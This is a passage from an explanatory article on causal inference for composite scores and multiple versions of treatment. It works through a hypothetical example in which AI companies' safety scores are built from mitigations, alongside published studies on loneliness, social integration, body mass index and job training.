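The second expression is the expected result of a hypothetical trial. Researchers would group companies with the same covariates and randomly split each group into two arms. Each company in one arm would get a bundle drawn at random from those that companies with the same covariates and a score of a+1 already have. Each company in the other arm would get a bundle drawn the same way, but from companies with a score of a. *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026) calls such a quantity a "version-mixed pairwise average causal effect".

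The proof has four steps. First, the average outcome at a given score is an average over the bundles at that score, weighted by how common they are. Second, the score can be omitted from each bundle's average outcome because it adds no information once the bundle is known. Third, if the bundle is unconfounded, companies that have it show what similar companies would experience with it. Fourth, consistency equates their observed outcomes with the potential outcomes in the formula.

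Suppose there are 80 companies, half of them large. With no mitigations, a large company would have 20 incidents a year and a small one 10. As before, filtering prevents 6 incidents, the classifier 3 and the reporting channel 1.

| | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Number with no mitigations (score 0) | 10 | 30 |
| Number with filtering only (score 1) | 24 | 1 |
| Number with a classifier only (score 1) | 3 | 1 |
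| Number with a reporting channel only (score 1) | 3 | 8 |
| Average incidents at score 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Average incidents at score 1 | 14.8 | 8.3 |
| Difference | 5.2 | 1.7 |

Without adjustment, companies that score 1 average 13.2 incidents and companies that score 0 average 12.5, so mitigations appear to do harm. This is due to confounding, because most companies with a mitigation are large. When we compare companies of the same size, a mitigation prevents 5.2 incidents in one size group and 1.7 in the other. The hypothetical trial would find the average of the two, 3.45, although no company in the example prevents that many incidents by adopting a mitigation.

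This reading assumes that companies with different bundles are comparable, not just companies with different scores. Comparing bundles with equal scores requires the same assumption. If the large companies with the riskiest models are the ones that filter, adjusting for size won't make companies with different bundles comparable. A researcher can compute the 3.45 without knowing which company has which bundle, but it is hard to judge whether the assumption is reasonable without knowing what the bundles are and why companies chose them.

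However, a variable like the health plan is no longer a problem. Something that affects incidents only through a company's choice of bundle just changes how common each bundle is, and the hypothetical trial uses those existing frequencies. In the surgery example, a trial that drew surgeons in the same proportions as among actual surgical patients would find an effect of 27.1 points.

Only one bundle has a score of 0, so the results above are ordinary averages of the three mitigations' effects. Above 0, both arms of the trial contain a mixture of bundles, and Caetano and colleagues show that the weights behind the comparison can then be negative and are not unique.

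### Loneliness and depression

VanderWeele and Hernán illustrate this reading with loneliness. Many different events and decisions can make a person lonely, and it is difficult to think of them as coming after the loneliness. They use data on 229 older adults in Chicago, each scored for loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80. They split the scores at the median, counting those above 35 as high.

People with high loneliness scored 2.44 points higher on depressive symptoms at the next follow-up, on a scale from 0 to 60, with a 95 percent interval from 0.03 to 4.85. This estimate is adjusted for earlier loneliness and depressive symptoms, age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education, psychiatric conditions and medication. The interval barely excludes zero, so the true difference could be very small.

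If the adjustment removes all confounding, 2.44 is the expected result of a trial that gives each person in one arm a kind of loneliness drawn from those above 35, and each person in the other arm a kind drawn from those at 35 or below. VanderWeele and Hernán acknowledge that nobody could run such a trial and that some confounding may remain. Confounding is hard to check for when nobody knows exactly what the underlying versions of loneliness are.

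### Questionnaires and other constructed measures

*Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) extends the result to scores that combine several items, such as questionnaire answers. Psychologists usually describe these scores with one of two models, which differ in how the items relate to an underlying variable η.

In a reflective model, the underlying variable causes the items. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses the example of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire with nine items. Each item scores from 0 to 3, and their sum, from 0 to 27, represents the severity of the depression behind the answers. For each item xᵢ,

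xᵢ = λᵢη + error

In a formative model, the items make up the underlying variable. Being married and having close friends are part of what it is to be socially integrated, so

η = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + … + λₙxₙ + error

A safety score looks more like a formative measure than a reflective one, since classifiers and reporting channels are part of what it counts. But a good safety culture could arguably lead a company to adopt all of its mitigations, which would make them reflective indicators of that culture.

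Neither equation implies that η affects anything. VanderWeele calls a model structural if it also assumes that the items are related to outcomes only through η. In a formative model, this means each item's effect must equal its λ times the effect of η, which is the same proportionality condition as for weights. In a reflective model, the items' associations with an outcome must be proportional to their λs, which researchers can test.

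The Satisfaction with Life Scale, a five-item questionnaire, fails the test. In *The Paradoxes, Perplexities, and Power of Factor Analysis*, VanderWeele describes a study of 12,998 people with an average age of 66. Those in the top third for life satisfaction were 0.74 times as likely to die within four years as those in the bottom third. When the items were taken separately, the ratio for four of them was between 0.72 and 0.85. For the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", it was 0.98, with an interval from 0.83 to 1.16.

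The five items are closely correlated, and a single factor explains much of the variation in people's answers. Researchers often take this as evidence that a scale measures one thing. But the correlations can't show whether η affects mortality or whether particular items, or the facts behind them, affect it separately. The same is true of a safety index whose components tend to rise and fall together.

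Reading the score's coefficient as an average over bundles doesn't require a structural model. VanderWeele lets K be the full set of item values, or the underlying reality they reflect, however complicated. If the regression of the outcome on the score and the covariates is correctly specified, the score's coefficient is the difference in average outcome between the two arms of the hypothetical trial, one with bundles drawn from those scoring a+1 and the other with bundles drawn from those scoring a.

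Theorem 8 assumes that the bundle determines the score exactly. VanderWeele also shows that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the score gives no further information about the outcome once we know the bundle and the covariates. The score can then contain some random error, as when two expert graders give the same bundle different marks.

This reading doesn't allow for a score that itself affects behaviour. VanderWeele mentions a physician whose comment on a measurement might lead a patient to change their habits, and a company might similarly respond to an embarrassing grade by fixing something. He handles such influences by including them in the definition of the version of treatment. This keeps the mathematics valid, but the bundle then includes the company's reaction to its own grade.

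### Social integration and heart disease

VanderWeele's main example is an index of social integration, which Chang and colleagues used to study 76,362 women in the Nurses' Health Study. The index adds up four items, each scored from 0 to 3: attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends, and marital status. The researchers measured these in 1992 and tracked new cases of coronary heart disease until 2014.

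The most integrated women, those in the top quarter of the index, developed heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of those in the bottom quarter (interval for the hazard ratio, 0.70 to 0.88). The researchers had adjusted for age, education, neighbourhood income, blood pressure, cholesterol, depressive symptoms and several other factors.

The researchers also looked at the items separately. Women who attended religious services more than once a week had a hazard ratio of 0.82, with an interval from 0.72 to 0.93. The other items all had ratios close to 1. The results were similar when they included all four items at once.

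Under the hypothetical-trial reading, 0.79 compares women who get a combination of marriage, friends, groups and church attendance drawn from the top quarter of the index with women who get one drawn from the bottom quarter. That could be a real effect, but it gives no reason to think a woman who raised her index by making more friends would reduce her risk of heart disease. Most of the association seems to come from one item, and even that part may reflect confounding.

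VanderWeele notes that the pattern varies by outcome. Religious attendance had the strongest association, or the only one, in studies of overall mortality and suicide as well, but marriage had a weaker association with lower mortality. The items also come in different versions, since marriages differ in quality and a community group might meet to play sport or cards. The full trial would first assign each woman a combination of the four items, then a particular kind of marriage and community group drawn from those found among women with the same combination.

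### When the mix changes

In the example with 80 companies, a point seems to do three times as much for a large company as for a small one. Yet each mitigation prevents the same number of incidents at both. The two averages differ only because the companies at score 1 chose different mitigations:

Large: 0.8 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.2

Small: 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.7

The same could happen with two countries, or with one industry in two different years. Gonçalves (2026), in *Latent variation in pathogen strain-specific effects under multiple-versions-of-treatment theory*, describes a similar problem for infections. Suppose a test detects a virus but not its strain, and some strains are more likely than others to put people in hospital. Being uninfected has only one version, like a score of 0, so the estimated effect of infection is an average of the strains' effects, weighted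 by how common each strain is among infected people with the same covariates. When a new variant of SARS-CoV-2 spreads, this average can change even if every strain is as dangerous as before and the population's immunity hasn't changed.

In *State policy heterogeneity analyses*, Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) show how a changing mix can mislead people who want to know where a policy works best. Many American states have passed laws to improve access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, but their provisions differ. Suppose one kind of law works better than another, and each kind has the same effect in every state. If the better kind is more common in states that monitor prescriptions, naloxone laws as a group will seem to work better alongside monitoring, even if monitoring makes no difference.

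Because an estimate depends on the mix of versions, it is also difficult to apply elsewhere, a problem that Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) discuss in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference*. Even when each version has the same effect in two populations, the average effect in one will usually apply to the other only if the versions occur in similar proportions in both. A regulator who had data only on large companies might order all other companies to gain a point and expect to prevent 5.2 incidents at each. If four-fifths of them opened a reporting channel, perhaps because it was cheapest, and the rest split evenly between the other two mitigations, the order would prevent an average of only 1.7 incidents per company.

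Researchers who have data on the versions can replace the existing mix with another. VanderWeele and Hernán discuss a study by Taubman and colleagues, who asked how much coronary heart disease there would be if everybody exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. They considered two ways this might happen. People who currently do less would either do exactly 30 minutes or do an amount drawn at random from the amounts done by people with similar covariates who already do at least 30. In both cases, people who already did at least 30 minutes would keep doing the same amount.

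These are different interventions, although both satisfy the instruction to exercise for at least 30 minutes. Estimating the effect of the first requires data on people who exercise for exactly 30 minutes. The first is more relevant if people are likely to do the minimum.

### Whether the average is useful

VanderWeele lists four limitations of this reading and illustrates some of them with body mass index. Bhaskaran and colleagues estimated from British medical records for 3.6 million people that never-smokers with an index of 30 had 1.21 times the mortality rate of those with an index of 25 (interval 1.20 to 1.22). In the corresponding trial, each person in one arm would get a history of diet, exercise and other habits drawn from people with an index of 30, and each person in the other arm would get one drawn from people with an index of 25.

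Nobody can list all these histories, so it isn't clear exactly what the 1.21 compares, however narrow the interval. Nobody can carry out the trial either, because researchers can't assign histories they don't know about. It is also hard to judge whether an analysis has removed all confounding when the versions are unknown.

The remaining limitation is that the reading depends on which covariates the analyst adjusts for. If an analyst adjusts for exercise, the two arms of the trial can no longer differ in exercise, so the estimate reflects only the other ways people come to have a higher or lower index. Among the large companies in the example, no company that filters scores 0, so adjusting for filtering would leave only companies without it to compare. Half of the non-filtering companies at score 1 have a classifier and half have a reporting channel, so the estimated effect would drop from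 5.2 to 2.

VanderWeele still thinks this reading "may be the best we can do" for composite exposures. Models with a single underlying variable have the same difficulty, because researchers would have to explain what it means to intervene on that variable, and different interventions might have different effects. If researchers gave up on causal interpretation, he expects that they and their readers would adopt a vague one without noticing. He also thinks rough estimates can suggest where to intervene first. For example, measures of purpose in life are more strongly associated with lower mortality than measures of happiness are, so purpose might be a better place to start.

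Rubinstein and colleagues are less positive. They write that grouping different policies produces averages "with no clear policy implication", and they would rather estimate a range for a policy's effect in each state. But they explain why researchers group policies. With 25 states on each side of a perfectly randomised comparison, a study could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.8 standard deviations. Splitting the policies into separate types would leave even fewer states in each group.

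VanderWeele's defence is more convincing for loneliness or body mass index, where nobody can list the versions, than for a safety score, whose builder starts with a list of components. He also recommends examining items separately when the data permit. With only a dozen or so AI companies, the data may not permit this, and incident counts may be enough to estimate only the average over existing bundles. That average could help a regulator judge how much existing mitigations have achieved, but it would not show on its own what a new requirement would add.

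## When a higher score contains less of some component

A company with a score of 0 has no mitigations, so a company with a score of 1 has one more. But a company with a score of 2 may lack the mitigation that a company with a score of 1 has. For example, a company that only filters its training data scores 1, and a company with an output classifier and a staff reporting channel scores 2. The second company has two mitigations that the first lacks, but it doesn't filter its training data, which is the most effective mitigation.

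Caetano and colleagues call this comparison incongruent. Two bundles one point apart are congruent if a single component is one unit higher and the rest are the same. If more than one component differs, the bundles are incongruent, and the higher-scoring bundle must have less of at least one component.

With three mitigations, there are nine ways to compare a bundle that scores 1 with a bundle that scores 2. The table shows how many more incidents the higher-scoring bundle prevents in each comparison, and an asterisk marks the incongruent ones.

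| From a score of 1 | To filtering and classifier | To filtering and reporting channel | To classifier and reporting channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 3 | 1 | −2* |
| Classifier | 6 | 4* | 1 |
| Reporting channel | 8* | 6 | 3 |

Each congruent comparison gives the effect of the one mitigation it adds. The incongruent comparisons range from −2 to 8 incidents prevented, although no mitigation in the example does harm and none prevents more than 6.

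### When a point appears to do harm

In the example with 80 companies, 30 large ones had a score of 1. Of these, 24 used filtering, 3 had a classifier and 3 had a reporting channel. Each would have had 20 incidents a year without mitigations, and its mitigation prevented 5.2 of them on average.

Suppose another 30 large companies have a score of 2. Three have filtering and a classifier, three have filtering and a reporting channel, and 24 have a classifier and a reporting channel. This could happen because a company has to filter its data before it trains a model, whereas it can add a classifier or a reporting channel at any time. Companies that start late might therefore pick up the two easier mitigations and skip filtering. On average these 30 companies prevent

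0.1 × 9 + 0.1 × 7 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.8 incidents

The companies that score 2 therefore have more incidents than the companies that score 1, 15.2 against 14.8, even though every mitigation helps every company. The reason is that filtering is much rarer among them:

| Mitigation | Share of companies at score 1 | Share at score 2 | Change in share | Incidents it prevents | Change × incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
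| Filtering | 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 6 | −3.6 |
| Classifier | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 3 | +2.4 |
| Reporting channel | 0.1 | 0.9 | +0.8 | 1 | +0.8 |
| Total | 1 | 2 | +1 | | −0.4 |

There is no confounding here, since each of the 60 companies would have had 20 incidents without mitigations. Randomisation wouldn't help, because if a regulator assigned bundles by lottery with these same probabilities, companies with a score of 2 would still do worse on average.

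The result depends on how common each bundle is. If the three bundles at score 1 were equally common, and the three at score 2 were too, each mitigation's share would rise from 0 to 1/3, 2/3 and 1 as the score went from 0 to 3. Each one-point rise would then prevent (6 + 3 + 1)/3 = 3.33 incidents.

### Pairing the bundles

To see what a difference between two scores contains, we can pair each of the 30 companies that score 1 with one of the 30 that score 2, then calculate how many more incidents the higher-scoring company in each pair prevents. The average over the pairs is −0.4 however we match them, because every company appears exactly once.

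Caetano and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let D be the score and Y the number of incidents prevented, and let s be a bundle with a score of d and s′ a bundle with a score of d−1. Then

E[Y | D = d] − E[Y | D = d−1] = Σ w(s, s′) × (effect of having s instead of s′)

where the sum covers every pair of bundles, congruent or incongruent. The effect is an average among companies that have s. The weights have to respect how common the bundles are: for any bundle, the weights on all the pairs that include it must add up to its share of the companies with that score.

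The theorem assumes that each component has a definite effect, with no hidden versions of its own, and that bundles are assigned to companies as if at random, at least among companies with the same covariates. Without these assumptions, the arithmetic still holds, but the differences within pairs are no longer causal effects.

Many sets of weights satisfy the rule. When the bundles are equally common, one can put a weight of 1/6 on each of the six congruent pairs:

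(3 + 1 + 6 + 1 + 6 + 3)/6 = 3.33

or a weight of 1/3 on each of the three incongruent pairs:

(−2 + 4 + 8)/3 = 3.33

The first sum averages what companies gain by adding a mitigation. The second averages the effects of three changes in which a company drops what it had and adopts the two mitigations it lacked. Both fit the data equally well, so a researcher can't determine from the data which description is right.

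With the unequal shares, a fully congruent description is impossible, because 24 companies only filter and just 6 companies at the higher score also filter. At least 18 of the 24 must therefore pair with a higher-scoring company that doesn't filter, which makes at least 60 percent of the weight incongruent. Matching companies at random makes 66 percent incongruent on average, and some matchings make all 30 pairs incongruent.

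### Additions and substitutions

Caetano and colleagues show that any incongruent comparison splits into one addition and one or more substitutions. One example is the comparison between the company that only filters and the company with a classifier and a reporting channel. If the first company switched from filtering to a classifier, its score would stay at 1 and it would prevent 3 fewer incidents. If it then added a reporting channel, it would prevent 1 more. The total change in incidents prevented is −3 + 1 = −2.

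It could also switch from filtering to a reporting channel, which prevents 5 fewer incidents, and then add a classifier, which prevents 3 more. The total is again −2, but the two steps contribute different amounts than before, so there is no unique way to divide the difference between having more mitigations and having other ones.

A substitution is in turn the difference between two additions. Adding a classifier to filtering prevents 3 incidents, and adding filtering to a classifier prevents 6. Both additions end at the same bundle, so a classifier alone must prevent 3 fewer incidents than filtering alone. Written entirely in terms of additions, the incongruent comparison is

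3 − 6 + 1 = −2

and the benefit of filtering enters with a minus sign. This is how a helpful mitigation can make a point look harmful. If filtering prevented 10 incidents instead of 6, the apparent effect of a point in the example would drop from −0.4 to −2.8.

An addition that has a minus sign in some pairs can have a plus sign in others, and the plus signs may be frequent enough to outweigh the minus signs in the total. In the example, the total is still negative because filtering's share falls by 0.6.

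### Two mixtures and a straight line

The difference can still be read as one between two mixtures of bundles. In the hypothetical trial, bundles drawn from companies at 2 would prevent 0.4 fewer incidents than bundles drawn from companies at 1, and this would be a real effect. The trial involves no pairing, so it doesn't matter that the pairs can be weighted in many ways.

Negative weights become a problem when someone interprets the −0.4 as an average effect of adding a mitigation, which VanderWeele and Hernán never claimed it was. A regulator could use the number to predict what would happen if the companies that score 1 took on the mix of bundles now found among companies that score 2. But this change would require 18 of the 24 filtering companies to stop filtering, which a regulator is unlikely to want.

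Researchers often regress the outcome on the score and report the slope without looking at individual steps. Suppose there are equal numbers of large companies at each score from 0 to 3, with the unequal shares at 1 and 2. The companies at these scores prevent averages of 0, 5.2, 4.8 and 10 incidents respectively, and the best-fitting line has a slope of 2.96.

The slope is a weighted average of the three steps. Caetano and colleagues show that its weights are never negative and are largest for steps near the average score. Here they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3:

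0.3 × 5.2 + 0.4 × (−0.4) + 0.3 × 5.2 = 2.96

This looks like a plausible average of 6, 3 and 1, and a reader who saw only the slope would have no reason to suspect that the middle step was negative. The same thing can happen in published work. Caetano and colleagues mention a study by Daniel Mejia and Pascual Restrepo, who average robbery and burglary rates and interpret the coefficient as the effect of more property crime on household spending. Two places can differ by one unit on that average because one has many more robberies and somewhat fewer burglaries.

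### How many pairs are incongruent

A score that counts K yes/no components has K × 2^(K−1) congruent pairs, because any of the K components can be the one that a company adds, and each of the other K−1 can be present or absent. The total number of pairs one point apart is C(2K, K−1), the number of ways to choose K−1 things from 2K.

| Components | Congruent pairs | All pairs | Congruent share |
|---|---|---|---|
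| 3 | 12 | 15 | 80% |
| 4 | 32 | 56 | 57% |
| 5 | 80 | 210 | 38% |
| 10 | 5,120 | 167,960 | 3% |

(The main text of the article prints the total as C(2K, K), which would give 20 pairs for three components. The totals it goes on to state, 15 and 56, fit C(2K, K−1), which is the formula that Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) prove in their *Supplementary Appendix*.)

With three mitigations, all three incongruent pairs lie between scores of 1 and 2. With yes/no components, a step up from the lowest score or up to the highest is always congruent, because only one bundle has no components and only one has all of them. If each component can take three values, three components are enough to make most pairs incongruent.

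These numbers count the pairs that could occur, and the share of weight on incongruent pairs in actual data can be very different. If all bundles with a given score are equally common, there is always a set of weights that uses only congruent pairs, even with ten components, because every bundle has the same number of congruent partners at the next score. But a score with only three components can have 60 percent of its weight on incongruent pairs. A researcher has more reason to check when a score has many components, but the weight on incongruent pairs depends on which bundles companies actually have.

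### Assumptions that remove the problem

Incongruent pairs do not distort the comparison between scores if adding any component has the same average effect at a given score. This is the condition that weights be proportional to effects, applied to averages. For example, if each of the three mitigations prevented 3 incidents, substituting one for another would make no difference, and every pair in the first table, including the three with asterisks, would show a gain of 3. The effect of adding a component may still change from one score to the next, but the regression slope equals that effect only if it is the same at every score.

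The other route allows mitigations to have different effects but restricts how companies choose them. Each company can be described by a list of the bundle it would have at each possible score. Caetano and colleagues assume that no company's list is incongruent, so a company that would filter at a score of 1 wouldn't drop filtering to reach 2. They also assume that companies with different lists are equally likely to end up at any given score. Together, these assumptions guarantee that at least one set of weights uses only congruent pairs.

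The assumption about lists is not enough, even though companies rarely abandon a mitigation to gain a point. Caetano and colleagues show why with an example about children's activities, which is easy to adapt to mitigations. Suppose some companies would start with filtering and then add a classifier, while others would start with a classifier and then add a reporting channel. No company ever drops a mitigation, but if all the companies in the first group stop at 1 and all those in the second go on to 2, the comparison is between filtering alone and a classifier plus a reporting channel. A one-point rise then appears to cause 2 extra incidents.

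This kind of sorting seems quite likely among AI companies. A company that has already adopted the strongest mitigation may see less need for others, and one that finds filtering too expensive may try to compensate with several cheaper measures. With data on the same companies over time, a researcher could look at what each company added when its score rose.

### Warning signs

The simplest check is to calculate the average amount of each component at each score. If any average falls as the score rises, some weight between those scores must be on incongruent pairs. In the example, the share of companies with filtering falls from 80 percent to 20 percent. Someone could do this check with published averages, without knowing any company's bundle.

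Part of the comparison can be incongruent even if no mitigation becomes less common as the score rises. With a fourth mitigation, such as testing by an outside laboratory, half the companies at a score of 1 might only filter and half might only have a classifier. At a score of 2, half might have both filtering and a classifier, and half might have a reporting channel and outside testing. Filtering and the classifier would stay at 50 percent, and the other two mitigations would rise from zero to 50 percent. But half the companies at the higher score would share no mitigation with any company at the lower score, so half the weight must be incongruent.

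To find the minimum, one can solve a linear programme, which is an optimisation problem in which the objective and the constraints are all linear. It looks for the weights that

- minimise the total weight on incongruent pairs
- are never negative
- add up, for each bundle, to that bundle's share of the companies with its score

For the 60 large companies, a solution is as follows:

| Score 1 (share) | Filtering and classifier (0.1) | Filtering and reporting channel (0.1) | Classifier and reporting channel (0.8) |
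|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (0.8) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6* |
| Classifier (0.1) | 0 | 0* | 0.1 |
| Reporting channel (0.1) | 0* | 0 | 0.1 |

If the minimum is zero, a researcher can describe the difference between the two scores as an average effect of additions, although other descriptions are possible, as the example with equal shares showed. If the minimum is well above zero, the researcher cannot describe the difference as an average effect of additions.

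### Comparing with zero, or comparing only congruent pairs

Caetano and colleagues propose two ways to avoid incongruent pairs. The simpler is to compare each score with zero. Only one bundle has a score of zero, so the result is an average of the effects of whole bundles, weighted by how common they are:

E[Y | D = d] − E[Y | D = 0] = Σ (share of s at score d) × (effect of s compared with nothing)

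These weights are unique and can't be negative. A score of 1 prevents 5.2 incidents and a score of 2 prevents 4.8, which is 2.4 per point. The calculation works for any aggregation rule and doesn't require data on the components. It also requires companies with different bundles to be alike only in how many incidents they would have with no mitigations, not in how well each mitigation would work for them.

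The drawback is that a regulator usually wants to know about the next point, and most companies already have some mitigations. Subtracting 5.2 from 4.8 gives −0.4 again. There may also be no company with a score of zero to compare with.

Researchers who have data on the components can estimate the effect of each addition separately and average the results, leaving out the incongruent pairs. Caetano and colleagues suggest weighting each congruent pair by the product of its two bundles' shares, then rescaling the weights to sum to 1. For the step from 1 to 2, the weighted average is 2.24 incidents per added mitigation, compared with −0.4 when the incongruent pairs are included.

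I would prefer 2.24 to −0.4 as a summary of the effect of additions, but the 2.24 depends on the choice of weights. Weighting the six congruent pairs equally gives 3.33, and rescaling the congruent weights from the linear programme gives 2. The most natural weights would reflect which additions companies would make. Estimating them would require knowing which bundle each company would have at a different score, and Caetano and colleagues consider the assumption needed for this hard to defend. A regulator considering a particular requirement could look up the effect of that addition instead of using an average.

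Congruent comparisons also depend on how finely one defines the components. Splitting a vague component such as "a classifier" makes its effect more definite, but Caetano and colleagues note that the splitting could continue indefinitely, down to an hour of homework with a particular mother at 12:39 pm on a particular day. Each split also makes congruent pairs rarer. Replacing each of the three mitigations with two yes/no items would reduce the congruent share of possible pairs from 80 to 24 percent. Caetano and colleagues therefore recommend the coarsest components that still have definite effects.

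### Children's activities

Caetano and colleagues examine how much this matters in practice using 2019 time diaries for 214 American children from poorer families. They add up each child's weekly hours of lessons, organised sports, volunteering, and before- and after-school programmes, rounding each activity to the nearest half-hour. The outcome is an index of social, emotional and behavioural skills with a standard deviation of 1. They compare simple averages without controlling for other differences between the children, so the results illustrate the method but don't show the activities' effects.

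Average time on lessons falls when total time rises from 1 hour to 1.5, and again when it rises to 2. Between 2.5 and 3 hours, average time on every activity except lessons falls. The lower bound from the linear programme on the weight of incongruent pairs is 38 percent at 1.5 hours, 34 percent at 2 hours and 40 percent at 2.5 hours. At 3 hours they have all the weight, because no child's 3-hour bundle matches a 2.5-hour bundle in the data with an extra half-hour of one activity. Of the 95 pairs of bundles in the data, only 19 are congruent.

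When all pairs are included, an extra half-hour is associated with an average decrease of 0.040 standard deviations in the skills index. Leaving out the incongruent pairs increases that average decrease to 0.087. At 2.5 hours, leaving them out changes the estimate from an increase of 0.103 to a decrease of 0.237. Comparing children who did any activities with those who did none gives an average decrease of 0.167.

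Some of these figures must come from tiny samples. At 2.5 hours, five different bundles each account for a fifth of the children, so there may have been only five children at that level. The standard errors of the two half-hour estimates are 0.035 and 0.063, so neither estimate is clearly different from zero. Caetano and colleagues reply that both estimates use the same children, so the gap between them reflects a difference in what they measure. That is a fair point about these 214 children, but the gap could easily be larger or smaller in another sample.

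The result is quite different in the full sample of 5,736, which Caetano and colleagues analyse in the appendix. There, an extra half-hour is associated with an increase of 0.016 when all pairs count and 0.002 when only congruent pairs do. Removing incongruent pairs thus almost eliminated the estimate for the full sample, though it doubled the estimate for the poorer children. Incongruent pairs can therefore create the appearance of an effect as well as hide one.

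### Groups with different mixes

Comparing each score with zero avoids incongruent pairs, but it doesn't make groups comparable with each other. At a score of 1, large companies prevented 5.2 incidents and small companies prevented 1.7, but the two groups had different mixes of mitigations.

Heiler and Knaus (2022), in *Effect or Treatment Heterogeneity?*, separate differences in the mix of treatment versions from real differences in effect. They first estimate each group's average effect using the versions its members actually received. They then recalculate it using the mix of versions in the whole treated population, while keeping the estimated effect of each version for that group. Any gap that remains between groups comes from the versions working differently for them.

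Of all companies with a score of 1 in the example, 62.5 percent filter, 10 percent have a classifier and 27.5 percent have a reporting channel. If large and small companies both had this mix, both would prevent 4.3 incidents on average, so the entire gap of 3.5 between them comes from their different mixes.

Heiler and Knaus apply the method to smoking in pregnancy, using data on 511,940 births. Researchers often treat smoking as a yes/no variable, and by that measure it reduces birth weight more for white mothers than for others, but white mothers who smoke also tend to smoke more. The effect differs by 69 grams between white and Black mothers, and different amounts of smoking account for 8 grams of that gap, or 12 percent. They account for about 17 percent of the gap between white and Hispanic mothers. Teenage smokers also smoke less than older ones, and again the amount explains only a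 small part of the difference in effect. With daily cigarettes divided into five categories, most of the variation in effects doesn't come from grouping different amounts together.

The mix matters more for Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged people aged 16 to 24. In a 1990s experiment, researchers gave randomly chosen applicants access to the programme. Four years later, access had raised weekly earnings by about $17.80 for men and $9.40 for women. The programme offered several kinds of vocational training, and men more often trained for crafts, which paid better than the service jobs women more often trained for. Heiler and Knaus estimate that with the same mix of training, the gains would have been $18.30 for men and $16.00 for women, which removes 73 percent of the gap between them.

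However, only access was random. Participants planned their training with counsellors, so the estimate relies on 55 background characteristics to make people with different training comparable. The sample of 9,708 is also too small to settle the question. The p-value is 0.26 for the original gap between men and women and 0.12 for the part due to training, so the gap behind the 73 percent figure may not exist.

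## The effect of one unit of safety investment

Suppose a regulator orders every AI company to raise its safety score by one point. In the running example, a company could comply by filtering its training data (6 incidents prevented a year), installing a classifier (3) or opening a reporting channel (1). An order to spend another million dollars on safety is just as incomplete, since a company could spend the money on any of the three, or on a report that prevents no incidents.

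Both orders lack an allocation rule, which sets how much of a rise in the score or the budget goes to each component. To compare rules, suppose that companies can adopt mitigations partially, such as by filtering half their data or running a classifier on half their outputs, and that half a mitigation earns half a point and prevents half as many incidents. A regulator could offer a subsidy that companies split equally between filtering and reporting, or could simply require them to open a reporting channel. A company with no spare money might meet that requirement by halving its use of its classifier to pay for the channel.

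| Policy | Filtering | Classifier | Reporting channel | Change in score | Incidents prevented | Incidents prevented per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for filtering and reporting | +0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Required channel, new money | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Required channel, money from the classifier | 0 | −0.5 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

The last policy raises the score and causes incidents, for the same reason that incongruent comparisons can make a point look harmful.

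### What an intervention on a total has to specify

Tsao and colleagues point out in *Lost in Aggregation* that causal claims about a total often leave the distribution of its components unstated. That distribution can give every company the same bundle, as in each row of the table, or assign bundles at random. If a random half of the companies add filtering and the other half add a reporting channel, a one-point rise again prevents 3.5 incidents on average. Bundles can also be drawn from those that companies already have, but then the effect is undefined for a score that no company has reached.

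Researchers usually make three assumptions when they report the effect of one more unit. Tsao and colleagues turn these assumptions into conditions that the distribution must meet.

The first condition, surgicality, is that the intervention sets the components regardless of what would normally determine them. If a regulator instead waited for companies to reach a score of 2 and counted their incidents, it would only be taking a sample, and confounding could make even useless mitigations seem to have an effect.

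The intervention must also follow the aggregation rule, so every bundle it produces for a score of 2 must score 2 under that rule. A company's score can rise because an index's publisher changes the weights, but we can learn little about the effect of that change from data collected under the old weights.

The third condition, value independence, is that a point has the same effect whatever score a company starts from. The rule "Adopt the most effective mitigation you lack" doesn't meet this condition, because the first point prevents 6 incidents, the second 3 and the third 1. Splitting each point equally between filtering and reporting does meet it, but only for the first two points, after which both are complete and only the classifier remains.

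Let rⱼ be the amount of component j that a rule adds per point, bⱼ the number of incidents that one unit of it prevents, and wⱼ its weight in the score. The amounts must add up to one point, so w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ = 1, and the effect of a point under the rule is

b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + … + bₙrₙ

### Instruments

Unmeasured confounding makes this effect hard to estimate when companies choose their own mitigations. Economists and epidemiologists often use an instrument, something that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome.

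Suppose the regulator has too little money to subsidise every company and draws the recipients by lottery. Some winners don't use the subsidy and some losers adopt mitigations anyway, but the two groups are alike on average before the draw, so any later difference between them is due to the subsidy. If winners score 0.4 points higher and have 1.4 fewer incidents, dividing 1.4 by 0.4 gives 3.5 incidents prevented per point.

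An instrument has to meet three requirements:

- Relevance: it changes the treatment.
- Exchangeability: it shares no causes with the outcome.
- The exclusion restriction: it affects the outcome only through the treatment.

Data can confirm the first. The other two depend on background knowledge or further assumptions, and researchers often argue about them.

Most instruments come from sources other than lotteries, such as laws, prices and genes. In 1991, Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used Americans' quarter of birth to estimate the effect of education on wages. The law kept pupils in school until a certain birthday, so those born early in the year could leave with slightly less schooling. Other researchers have used restaurant prices to study the effect of calories on body mass index, genes to study the effect of body mass index on heart disease, and savings rates to study the effect of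 national income on democracy. Tsao and colleagues point out that education, calories, body mass index and national income are all totals.

To see what an instrument estimates in such cases, let dⱼ be the amount by which it raises component j. It then raises the score by w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ and prevents b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ incidents. In a large sample, the instrumental-variable estimate is therefore

(b₁d₁ + … + bₙdₙ) / (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ)

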